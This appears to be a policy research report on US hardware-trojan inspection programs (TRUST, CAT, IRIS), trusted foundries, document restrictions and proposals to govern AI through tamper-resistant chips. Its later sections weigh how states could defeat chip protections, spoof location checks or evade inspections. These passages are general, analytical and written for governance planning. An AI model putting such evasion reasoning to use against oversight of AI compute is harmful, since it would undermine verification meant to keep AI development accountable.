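Supporters of inspection and supporters of factory data agree that a trusted foundry isn't enough, but for different reasons.

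The argument for inspection is that it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. A security clearance is a judgment about a person, and the panel noted that the government can reasonably assume, but never prove, that cleared staff haven't sabotaged a chip. NSA's Level 2 includes attacks by a single cleared American. If one cleared insider is a realistic threat, a factory full of cleared workers still needs an independent check on what it makes. A teardown provides one, at least for the chips the laboratory destroys.

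Those who favor factory data argue that the government has been guarding the wrong stage. The Trusted Foundry had put most of its protection around fabrication, but the panel rated tampering as unlikely during mask making and wafer fabrication, and likely during design, packaging, testing and configuration. The panel argued that a modern factory is so automated and closely monitored that an adversary would have great difficulty changing a chip there unnoticed.

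This also challenges inspection, because the Air Force workflow compares a chip with its layout and so can't find a Trojan that entered during design. It could still catch a chip swapped during packaging, but only if that chip is in the sample. If the panel is right, laboratories should put more effort into design verification.

The panel's view of factories deserves some caution. Several members worked for companies that make or design chips, including Intel, IBM and Qualcomm, and these companies would benefit if the military bought more from ordinary production lines. But the panel also included NSA's head of hardware reverse engineering and a manager from Sandia, and its report represents a consensus. A stronger reason for caution is that the lone insider Dorschel and colleagues describe could alter the layout before production, and the factory's process data would still look normal.

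Unlike the alternatives, the trusted foundry keeps classified designs from unauthorized people. Inspection can't restore secrecy after a design is stolen. But the trusted foundry offers this protection only for older technology. DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process in March 2023 and at the time had no plan to accredit anything more advanced.

One example of this limit is a military GPS receiver whose developers needed a chip that no trusted supplier could make. The department first refused to exempt them from its rules, then approved alternative safeguards that became the model for quantifiable assurance. Getting access to the technology took more than two years. The program required its contractors to give JFAC the complete design, but licensing restrictions kept important purchased blocks out of the files. Without them, JFAC couldn't fully rebuild the design and check it independently,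 so it would have only part of a reference design to compare with the finished chip.

The department told its inspector general that it couldn't plan a move to quantifiable assurance until someone proved that the new method protects chips at least as well as a trusted foundry. The congressional committee that ordered the review worried that this standard was impossible to meet. The standard is also one-sided. Coleman found that the trusted foundry process assumes, but doesn't verify, that good commercial practice keeps chips free of tampering, so there is no measured level of protection for the new method to match.

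The panel recommended using both a trusted foundry for designs that must stay secret and factory data to check whether anyone has altered the chip. Rambus, a company that sells security technology for chips, likewise sees NSA's August 2026 guidance as adding to the existing trusted supplier rules, not replacing them. The panel reserved physical examination by JFAC for its highest level of integrity checking, so most military chips would never go to a laboratory under its plan.

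## What stayed in government and what became public or commercial

The results of TRUST, CAT and IRIS ended up in several places. Defense laboratories received some instruments and software, contractors kept much of the rest, and universities published many of their methods. Even when a government laboratory receives a machine, the company that built it may sell copies to anyone, and the people who know how to use it may move to another employer. The contractors' scores on TRUST and IRIS have never been public.

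### Instruments and software

Instruments are the easiest output to trace because agencies tend to announce them. The Navy's Crane laboratory got SRI's scanning optical microscope from IRIS, and Sandia was chosen to receive four tools from CAT. The laboratories didn't necessarily have exclusive access to this technology. Only one of the Sandia tools has been publicly identified, and Zeiss had put it on the market about three years before Sandia was selected.

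The clearest software transfer came from TRUST. Hsia writes that Raytheon moved its tools to the Air Force Research Laboratory's Mixed Signal Design Center in 2012, about a year after Raytheon's last phase was due to end. Researchers there combined the tools with Cadence's commercial design software and tried to check five circuits. For each one, they compared a netlist from the original design with one recovered from the layout.

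The two netlists matched for four of the five circuits. The first, a one-bit adder, matched only after people corrected the netlists by hand, for example by reordering components. For the next three, Cadence's software produced both netlists, so Hsia considered a match unsurprising. The fifth was an encryption circuit, and the tools couldn't produce its reference netlist. None of the circuits contained a planted change, so the trial could reveal false alarms but not missed Trojans. It also started from layout files, not manufactured chips. By March 2014, the Air Force had the software but had demonstrated very little of what it could do with it.

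According to *The Integrity of FPGA Designs*, Luna's FPGA software turned a bitstream back into a readable netlist, although manufacturers don't fully document the bitstream format. A program called the Change Detection Platform then compared the netlist with the designer's source code and listed any differences. Luna was also developing a second program for cases where the only trusted reference is a datasheet, which is close to the problem IRIS posed.

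DARPA paid for part of this work through TRUST and IRIS, but Luna described the software as its own and had other customers in mind. An aerospace company could use it to confirm that a bitstream matched the intended design. An owner who had lost the source code for an obsolete FPGA could use it to recover the design and move it to a newer part.

Luna soon sold the business to MacAulay-Brown, a privately held defense contractor, because it wanted to concentrate on fiber optics and depend less on government spending. The group's employees and intellectual property were to move to MacAulay-Brown, according to Luna Innovations' *Luna Sells Secure Computing and Communications Group* (2013). MacAulay-Brown already had military and intelligence customers, so the government could presumably still buy the group's services, but it's unclear what rights the government had to use the software without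 the company.

Less is known about the software from IRIS. DARPA announced in 2014 that "advanced software and equipment" had gone to military partners, but it named only the microscope.

### Test chips and trained people

The test articles may be the most valuable thing the programs made, because somebody knew exactly what was wrong with each one. A laboratory that still had the chips and a record of their flaws could use them to test a new method today.

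It isn't clear that any laboratory does. USC's Information Sciences Institute made the test articles for both DARPA programs, and DARPA distributed the IRIS ones to its contractors. Hsia's thesis has a 27-page public appendix listing the standard cells in five TRUST test articles, so Air Force researchers had at least the parts lists in 2015, though these don't identify the planted changes.

Much of the expertise in making such tests stayed at USC. Besides its work for TRUST and IRIS, the university's Information Sciences Institute lists a study of tampering that shortens a chip's life and an "adversarial challenge team" for a DARPA project on FPGA firmware.

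The Air Force trained some of its own people too. Seery, Hsia and Tatum, all second lieutenants, wrote master's theses on TRUST in 2014 and 2015, and Hsia and Tatum built on Seery's work. Hsia also published the new software in full, in an appendix of nearly 90 pages. It isn't publicly known whether any of the three stayed in the field, and the 2023 review panel still found that the national security community had too few people for this work.

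The table sets out who had each kind of output after the programs.

| Output | Program | Who had it afterward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | TRUST | Unknown | No transfer announced |
| | CAT | Sandia, chosen for four tools; Zeiss sold at least one of the models | Sandia's account and Zeiss's commercial launch |
| | IRIS | Crane | Announcement by DARPA |
| Software | TRUST | Air Force Research Laboratory; Luna, then MacAulay-Brown | Hsia; Luna Innovations |
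| | CAT | Unknown | None |
| | IRIS | Unnamed military partners; Luna, then MacAulay-Brown | DARPA; Luna Innovations |
| Test articles | TRUST | Unknown, though Air Force researchers had parts lists | Hsia |
| | CAT | Unknown | None |
| | IRIS | Contractors during the program; unknown since | DARPA |
| Measured results | TRUST | Unknown | No scores published |
| | CAT | Partly public | Contractors' papers |
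| | IRIS | Program scores unknown; Princeton's results public | Subramanyan and colleagues |
| Trained people | TRUST | USC, MacAulay-Brown and the Air Force, at least at first | Project list, Luna's sale and three theses |
| | CAT | Unknown | None |
| | IRIS | USC and MacAulay-Brown, at least at first | Project list and Luna's sale |
| Published methods | TRUST | Public, including the scoring method | *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* |
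| | CAT | Public, including the two-photon laser method | Contractors' papers |
| | IRIS | Public, including software methods for interpreting netlists | Subramanyan and colleagues |
| All six | RAVEN | Unknown | Nothing documented |

### How the Defense Department restricts papers

TRUST's contractors and scorers presented some of their work at GOMACTech, a conference on government microelectronics. Little of that work is available because the conference restricted papers by default. In a notice attached to DARPA's 2008 paper on the program, the conference chair, Gerry Borsuk, told participants on 1 June 2008 that the CD-ROM of proceedings as a whole and every unmarked paper on it were "Distribution X". Only papers marked "Approved for Public Release" were free of constraints.

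The letters come from a system defined in the Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on Technical Documents* (1987). An earlier version of the document dates from 1984.

| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone, including foreign governments |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Defense Department and its contractors |
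| E | The Defense Department only |
| F | Only those the responsible office approves |
| X | US government agencies, and people or companies eligible to receive export-controlled data |

These markings are separate from security classification. Statement X applied only to unclassified documents, so a restricted GOMACTech paper isn't necessarily secret. A later Department of Defense instruction abolished X and moved such documents to statement C, with export control as the reason. This narrowed access, because an eligible American company with no government contract could have asked for a TRUST paper under X but wouldn't qualify under C.

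The 1987 directive gives several reasons for restricting a document, and more than one could apply to a report of TRUST's scores. Officials may withhold test results that would unfairly help or hurt a product's manufacturer, as well as evaluations of a contractor's performance. DTIC's *Guide to Marking Documents* (2023), from the department's technical archive, also lists vulnerability information. That could include a report on which Trojans the inspectors missed, which would be very useful to someone designing another.

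Contractors can add restrictions of their own. Where the government has only "limited rights" to a company's technical data, it may use the data but generally can't share them outside the government without the company's permission. A defense laboratory could therefore own a tool but be unable to show another contractor the documents that explain it.

University research is easier to publish because the directive normally assigns statement A to fundamental research, including applied work that a university does on its own campus. This probably helps explain why Princeton could publish its IRIS results, including the percentage of gates its software recognized in each circuit, while Raytheon's scores remain unavailable. The public record therefore overrepresents university work. The open papers on IRIS contain a lot of netlist analysis and almost nothing about what the companies did.

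The GOMACTech papers that the government released are similarly selective. They include an overview of TRUST, an explanation of the scoring and Luna's description of its products. Luna refers readers to another GOMACTech paper, from 2011, for details of its comparison methods.

None of this explains the gaps in CAT's record, because the directive covers the Defense Department and IARPA belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. CAT's contractors may have wanted to protect trade secrets, or IARPA may have had its own rules.

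### What the missing scores can show

The official reasons for withholding a score apply to good and bad scores alike. Publishing the details would help an attacker learn what the inspectors could and couldn't see, whether Raytheon found 99 percent of the altered transistors or 60 percent. The lower score would also embarrass Raytheon.

An agency has more reason to publicize a success than a failure, and DARPA announced the microscope and the laser repair from IRIS. It could also have said that TRUST met its targets without describing any Trojans, so the lack of such a statement is weak evidence that the program fell short. To illustrate with invented numbers, if DARPA would publish nothing about 80 percent of successes and 95 percent of failures, someone who began by thinking success and failure equally likely should lower the chance of success to about 46 percent.

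A document's age is also a poor guide to whether it is still restricted. Under the 1987 directive, offices should review their documents and release more when they can, but a marking stays in force until the responsible office changes it. A paper from 2008 may still be restricted because nobody has reviewed it since.

### A state capability or early access

This record could mean that the United States built a chip-inspection ability that others lack, or that it paid for early access to tools that equipment makers, universities and commercial reverse engineers already had or soon acquired.

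Government work that predates TRUST supports the second account. The Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Integrated Circuit Testing Facility*, a web page with a copyright date of 2001–2002, describes a government laboratory with electron microscopes, a focused ion beam and laser tools for isolating faults. Its engineers took undocumented chips apart to learn how to reproduce them, mainly so that the military could replace parts nobody made any more. TRUST was therefore an attempt to make an existing skill faster and more reliable. Collins's 2007 list of technical challenges fits this, since it includes doing destructive reverse engineering in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost.

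Collins's slides also name three commercial reverse engineering companies, Chipworks, Semiconductor Insights and CPU Tech, and say that "the government can benefit from commercial practices". Chipworks and Semiconductor Insights were Canadian. According to the Ottawa Business Journal's *Intelligent move*, Semiconductor Insights grew out of MOSAID, which dissected memory chips and sold detailed circuit diagrams in the 1980s. Semiconductor Insights became independent in 1989, later took the name TechInsights, and merged with Chipworks in 2016.

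When the merger was announced, TechInsights (2016) said its laboratories could analyze state-of-the-art chips. The company now advertises more than 200 corporate clients, and *TechInsights Wiki* (Nenni, 2023) lists government agencies among its customers. A government may therefore not need its own laboratory to get a chip analyzed, if the company is willing to do the work.

These are mostly TechInsights' claims about itself, and its usual work is easier than TRUST's in one important way. A client who suspects that a competitor has copied a patented circuit needs to see only that circuit. TechInsights could be excellent at this without being able to check a whole chip in 120 hours.

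Open research comes closer to the inspector's job. Puschner and colleagues published both their images and their scores, so anyone can try to improve on their results. Those results can't be compared directly with TRUST's because the measures differ, but TRUST's contractors haven't released this kind of evidence. Europe also holds the X-ray record, though American researchers shared in it.

CAT fits the second account best. IARPA expected the tools to spread, and they did. The Zeiss machine was on sale before Sandia's selection, and DCG's laser method was in the open literature by 2013. IARPA may have gained influence over which tools existed, if DCG was right that nobody else would have paid for its work in the near term.

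The evidence on software supports the first account somewhat more. When Princeton's researchers published their IRIS work in 2013, they wrote that fully automatic reverse engineering was not a well-studied problem, so DARPA seems to have funded the field early. Contractors may have gone further in work they couldn't publish. Universities are still trying to automate the process. *Reverse Engineering for Integrated Circuits*, an undated University of Florida project page, describes existing practice as ad hoc, error-prone and dependent on experts, so a defense laboratory with a dependable automatic system would have a capability that the Florida researchers lack.

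The budget record makes that doubtful, at least for the years just after the programs. The National Academies' workshop report says the Defense Department planned, starting in fiscal 2017, to improve its laboratories' ability to evaluate chips. By then TRUST was long over, and Crane had received its IRIS microscope two years earlier.

The government's most distinctive advantage in inspecting chips is probably that it can compare them with designs that commercial firms ordinarily can't get, such as the layouts of classified military chips. Tatum, who isn't always reliable on TRUST's history, writes that the program kept libraries of designs owned by the Defense Department, including classified components. With those designs and cleared staff, a defense laboratory can do inspections that an outside company can't, even if the company has equal or better equipment. The advantage largely disappears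 for commercial parts, since the government usually doesn't have their designs either.

No published trial has given the same altered chips to both a defense laboratory and a commercial firm. TRUST's test articles would be well suited to such a trial if someone has kept both the chips and the records of how they were altered.

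## What the programs show about a state's ability to attack protected chips

A protected chip is built to keep something, such as an encryption key, from the person holding it, or to enforce a limit that the holder would like to remove. An attacker would want many of the same tools that the inspection programs used for imaging a chip, singling out one transistor and changing the wiring, though defeating protected chips was not a stated aim of those programs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chipmakers need failure analysis to manufacture chips, and that the same methods help attackers. They add that electron microscopes and ion beam machines are getting cheaper.

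### From inspecting a chip to attacking one

An attacker has to learn how the protection works and then defeat it on a particular chip. Inspection skills carry over much better to the first task than to the second.

An attacker can destroy as many copies of a chip as they can buy while learning how it works, because every copy has the same layout. They usually have no reference design, so the work resembles IRIS more than TRUST. In other ways, it is easier than inspection. An inspector has to check everything that matters, but an attacker only has to find and understand the circuits that protect the chip, and can try again on another copy if a guess is wrong.

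O'Gara and colleagues note that shrinking features and extra metal layers make it harder for attackers to find a chip's security circuits and for defenders to find a Trojan. A laboratory that gets better at one of these searches probably gets better at the other.

Defeating the protection on a particular chip is different, because a secret may exist only inside that one chip, and perhaps only while the chip works. Delayering, TRUST's main method, would destroy the secret, so it is of little direct use here. The tools from CAT and IRIS, such as DCG's laser, matter more because some of them worked on running chips.

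However, the engineers could run those chips on a tester and in some cases had the layout, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the chips had sensors to detect intrusion. A protected chip may erase its secret or disable itself when someone opens it, and no public result from these programs involves a chip like that. The programs demonstrated several skills needed to attack a protected chip, but they did not demonstrate such an attack.

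How much a mistake matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to remove a usage limit can ruin a few chips and carry on with the rest. But extracting a key stored in one captured device may allow only one attempt, and most of the inspectors' methods rely on having spare samples.

### What public spending reveals

The announced contracts show the minimum the United States spent on these programs, but not the minimum it can do. In 2017, years after CAT began, the Defense Department's laboratories still had trouble with chips below 45 nm.

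The public figures could understate a state's ability to attack protected chips if they leave out classified work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions rumors of private US government projects whose tamper defenses may be more advanced than anything public. If the government has unpublished defenses, it may have unpublished attacks too, but rumors are not enough to estimate how good they are.

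The same laboratories were also slow, but speed matters less for attack than for inspection, because an intelligence agency that wants the contents of one important chip might be willing to give a team of experts a year to extract them.

The open market is a better guide to a state's ability to attack protected chips than the budgets of the US programs. A state with money can buy much of the equipment and read the published methods, so it doesn't need a program of its own like CAT. Trained people may be harder to find, since even the United States was short of them in 2023.

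### Germany and states that publish less

Germany's research ministry has funded projects on trustworthy electronics, including ZEUS and VE-VIDES. *Trustworthy Integrated Circuits*, a paper by Rama, Ayache and colleagues that was partly funded through VE-VIDES, gives some idea of the aims. It defines trustworthiness in terms of correct function, reliability, security and functional safety, which means that a chip doesn't cause harm when it fails. The researchers came from the German armed forces' university in Munich, the University of Lübeck, the design-software company Synopsys and the automotive software company CARIAD.

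They concentrate on problems that arise before a chip is manufactured, which they gathered partly from discussions with chip designers and verification engineers. This work is separate from taking finished chips apart. It is closest to TRUST's design task, but broader, because it covers random faults and aging as well as sabotage.

Germany may still be able to attack protected chips. A research ministry has good reasons to help carmakers design safer chips, and a military or intelligence program would probably have a different sponsor and might publish nothing. The country has some of the relevant equipment, since researchers have X-rayed a chip's wiring at a German synchrotron.

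Comparing budgets wouldn't establish a state's ability to attack protected chips either. Rama and colleagues cite a 2017 DARPA plan to invest $1.5 billion over five years in the US semiconductor industry. That is more than 30 times the announced TRUST contracts, but the money was meant to advance the industry in general, so it is almost no evidence of how well anyone can inspect or attack a chip.

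A state that publishes less may have no program or may have kept one secret. A modern chip industry is better evidence that a state can attack chips, because its factories need failure-analysis equipment and people who can use it. Collins described TRUST's adversary in those terms. But having an industry doesn't show how fast a state's analysts work, how often they ruin a chip or whether they can handle the newest nodes. An outsider can reasonably say that such a state could attack some chips, but it is much harder to say how many or at what cost.

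### State attackers in proposals for AI chips

Those two unknowns matter a great deal for recent proposals to enforce rules on artificial intelligence through the chips that run it. Under these proposals, a chip might report its location, count its computations or stop working unless someone renews its license. The chip's owner, which may be a state, is then a possible attacker.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, warns that commercial protections are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand. It distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and fear discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial one, they don't care whether they are caught.

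The protection a chip needs depends on the setting. O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can afford to defeat it, tamper-resistant if some can, and tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has tried. Tamper evidence may be enough against a covert attacker if inspectors can reach the chip, but it doesn't stop an attacker who doesn't mind being detected.

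The British research agency ARIA commissioned the most detailed proposal, which is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a secure enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) aim for flexHEGs to resist even state-level attackers, though they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. In the technical volume, Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, but they find the cost per device difficult to estimate.

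The evidence behind that judgment is thin. Petrie and Aarne count four products with the highest rating for physical security under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but it is unclear how they would fare against a state. AI chips are also harder to enclose, because a single one can give off 1,200 watts of heat. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and fast connections between chips as unsolved problems, since both have to cross the enclosure's wall. It also says there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

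None of the 84 entries in Petrie and Aarne's bibliography is about the American inspection programs TRUST, CAT, IRIS or RAVEN. CNAS mentions DARPA as a possible funder of new research. Leaving out the programs probably does little harm to Petrie and Aarne's estimates of attackers' abilities, because the programs published no scores and no tests against active protection. It matters more for their plans to inspect chips, where TRUST's scoring methods would be useful.

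Petrie and Aarne suggest that a secret effort to evade a treaty might involve hundreds of specialists, and that a state that openly broke one might assign thousands. A state that helped design the hardware could also plant a subtle weakness in it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this kind of compromise a more serious threat than tampering with finished chips, because a single change in design, packaging or manufacture can affect a whole production run.

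### One chip or a hundred thousand

Little in the record of the inspection programs contradicts the pessimistic view that a capable state will defeat the protection on any single chip if it tries hard enough. An attacker with enough copies can study the protection for years, and a defender can't easily change a chip after selling it.

Ansari accepts that states can alter or reverse engineer individual chips, but argues that such attacks don't scale. According to O'Gara and colleagues, developers typically train the most advanced AI systems on more than 100,000 chips, so a state that wanted to escape a limit on training would have to alter a great many. If inspectors visited, it would also have to hide the alterations.

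The table illustrates this for a data center with 100,000 chips, assuming that one machine can alter one chip a day and that inspectors examine 300 chips at random and recognize every altered one. The rate of one chip a day is invented, since nobody has published a real one.

| Chips altered | Machine time | Chance that inspectors find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 0.3% |
| 100 | 100 days | 26% |
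| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 95% |
| 10,000 | 27 years | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 years | 100% |

Random inspection works well against attacks that need many chips, because inspectors would almost certainly detect an attack that altered 10,000 chips. They would almost certainly miss an attack that altered only one.

The cost argument is less secure because it depends on how long each chip takes to alter. Ansari calls altering thousands of chips one by one economically implausible, but at one chip an hour, 100,000 chips would take about 11 machine-years, which a determined state could manage in about a year with a dozen machines. At one chip a week, they would take more than 1,900 machine-years. Without a measured time per chip, it is hard to know which estimate is closer.

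Some attacks also need only one chip. Petrie and Aarne give the example of stealing sensitive data, such as a trained AI model, which a state might do by compromising a single device. A physical attack on one chip might also expose a secret that many chips share, or a flaw in the protection's logic that the state could then exploit on every chip that uses it. Designers can reduce the danger from shared secrets by giving every chip its own, and the danger from flaws through outside review and updates, but they can't rule out flaws.

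### When inspectors can reach the chips, and when they can't

Many proposals for international agreements on AI don't rely on the chip alone. Of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), seven include on-site inspectors and only four include verification by the chip itself. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, the parties would also use tamper-proof cameras and measure each site's power, heat and network traffic. If this didn't give enough assurance, the operators would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. A state that had secretly defeated the protection on its chips would still have to get past the other checks.

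Inspectors can check for tampering only on chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden data centers is the first part of a verification system to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably spot a site that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At a hidden site, evidence of tampering doesn't help because no inspector will see it. The protection then has to work without inspections, and the main obstacle for an attacker is the cost of defeating each chip.

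Smuggled chips pose the same problem. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each chip had needed a day on a machine before it could be used, about 600 machines would have had to run continuously for those two years. Protection that takes this long to defeat could reduce smuggling considerably, even if a state laboratory could defeat it on any particular chip.

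A check can also be useful when an attacker interferes with it. A chip's location can be estimated from how quickly it answers a signal from a known place. A state could delay the answer, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the range of possible locations would then become suspiciously wide, perhaps covering the whole globe. Regulators could then ask about that chip, even without knowing where it was.

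The Chip Security Act sets a lower standard than the flexHEG proposal. As of mid-November 2026, Congress was considering including the act in the annual defense bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques already feasible when the bill becomes law. Periodic audits at the customer's site would meet this requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that inspections should be random because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence.

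The public dispute over the bill has mostly been about whether tracking is possible at all. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if Nvidia can meet the requirements, a state might still be able to disable the tracking.

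### Inspecting the protection itself

The flexHEG proposal would also need inspectors of the kind TRUST tried to develop, because countries would have to trust that nobody had put a back door in the protective hardware. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking a sample of parts and destructively reverse engineering them to confirm that they match the design documents. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the suggested rate is about one finished device in 1,000. If a batch contained 1,000 altered devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be

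1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%

(A footnote in the proposal mislabels this as the chance of sampling none.) To save money, inspectors could fully image only some of the sampled chips. If they imaged one in ten, the chance of imaging an altered chip would drop to about 10 percent. Both figures assume that imaging always reveals the change, which the trials on real chips don't support.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, so sampling one in 1,000 would mean imaging about 20,000 chips. ZEISS's advertised speed implies 4 to 18 days per 800 mm² chip, or about 220 to 1,000 machine-years for the whole sample. Imaging only a 10 mm² protective processor on each chip would cut this to between 3 and 12 machine-years, but would miss changes elsewhere on the chip.

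The flexHEG designs would be open source so that every country could check them, but this would also help attackers. Any state's laboratory would have the reference design that IRIS's analysts lacked, and could start looking for weaknesses immediately. The proposal argues that secrecy would mostly keep out independent reviewers, because the main attackers would be the participating states, which would know how the system worked anyway. If that is right, the enclosure and the secrets inside each chip have to withstand attackers who already have the designs.
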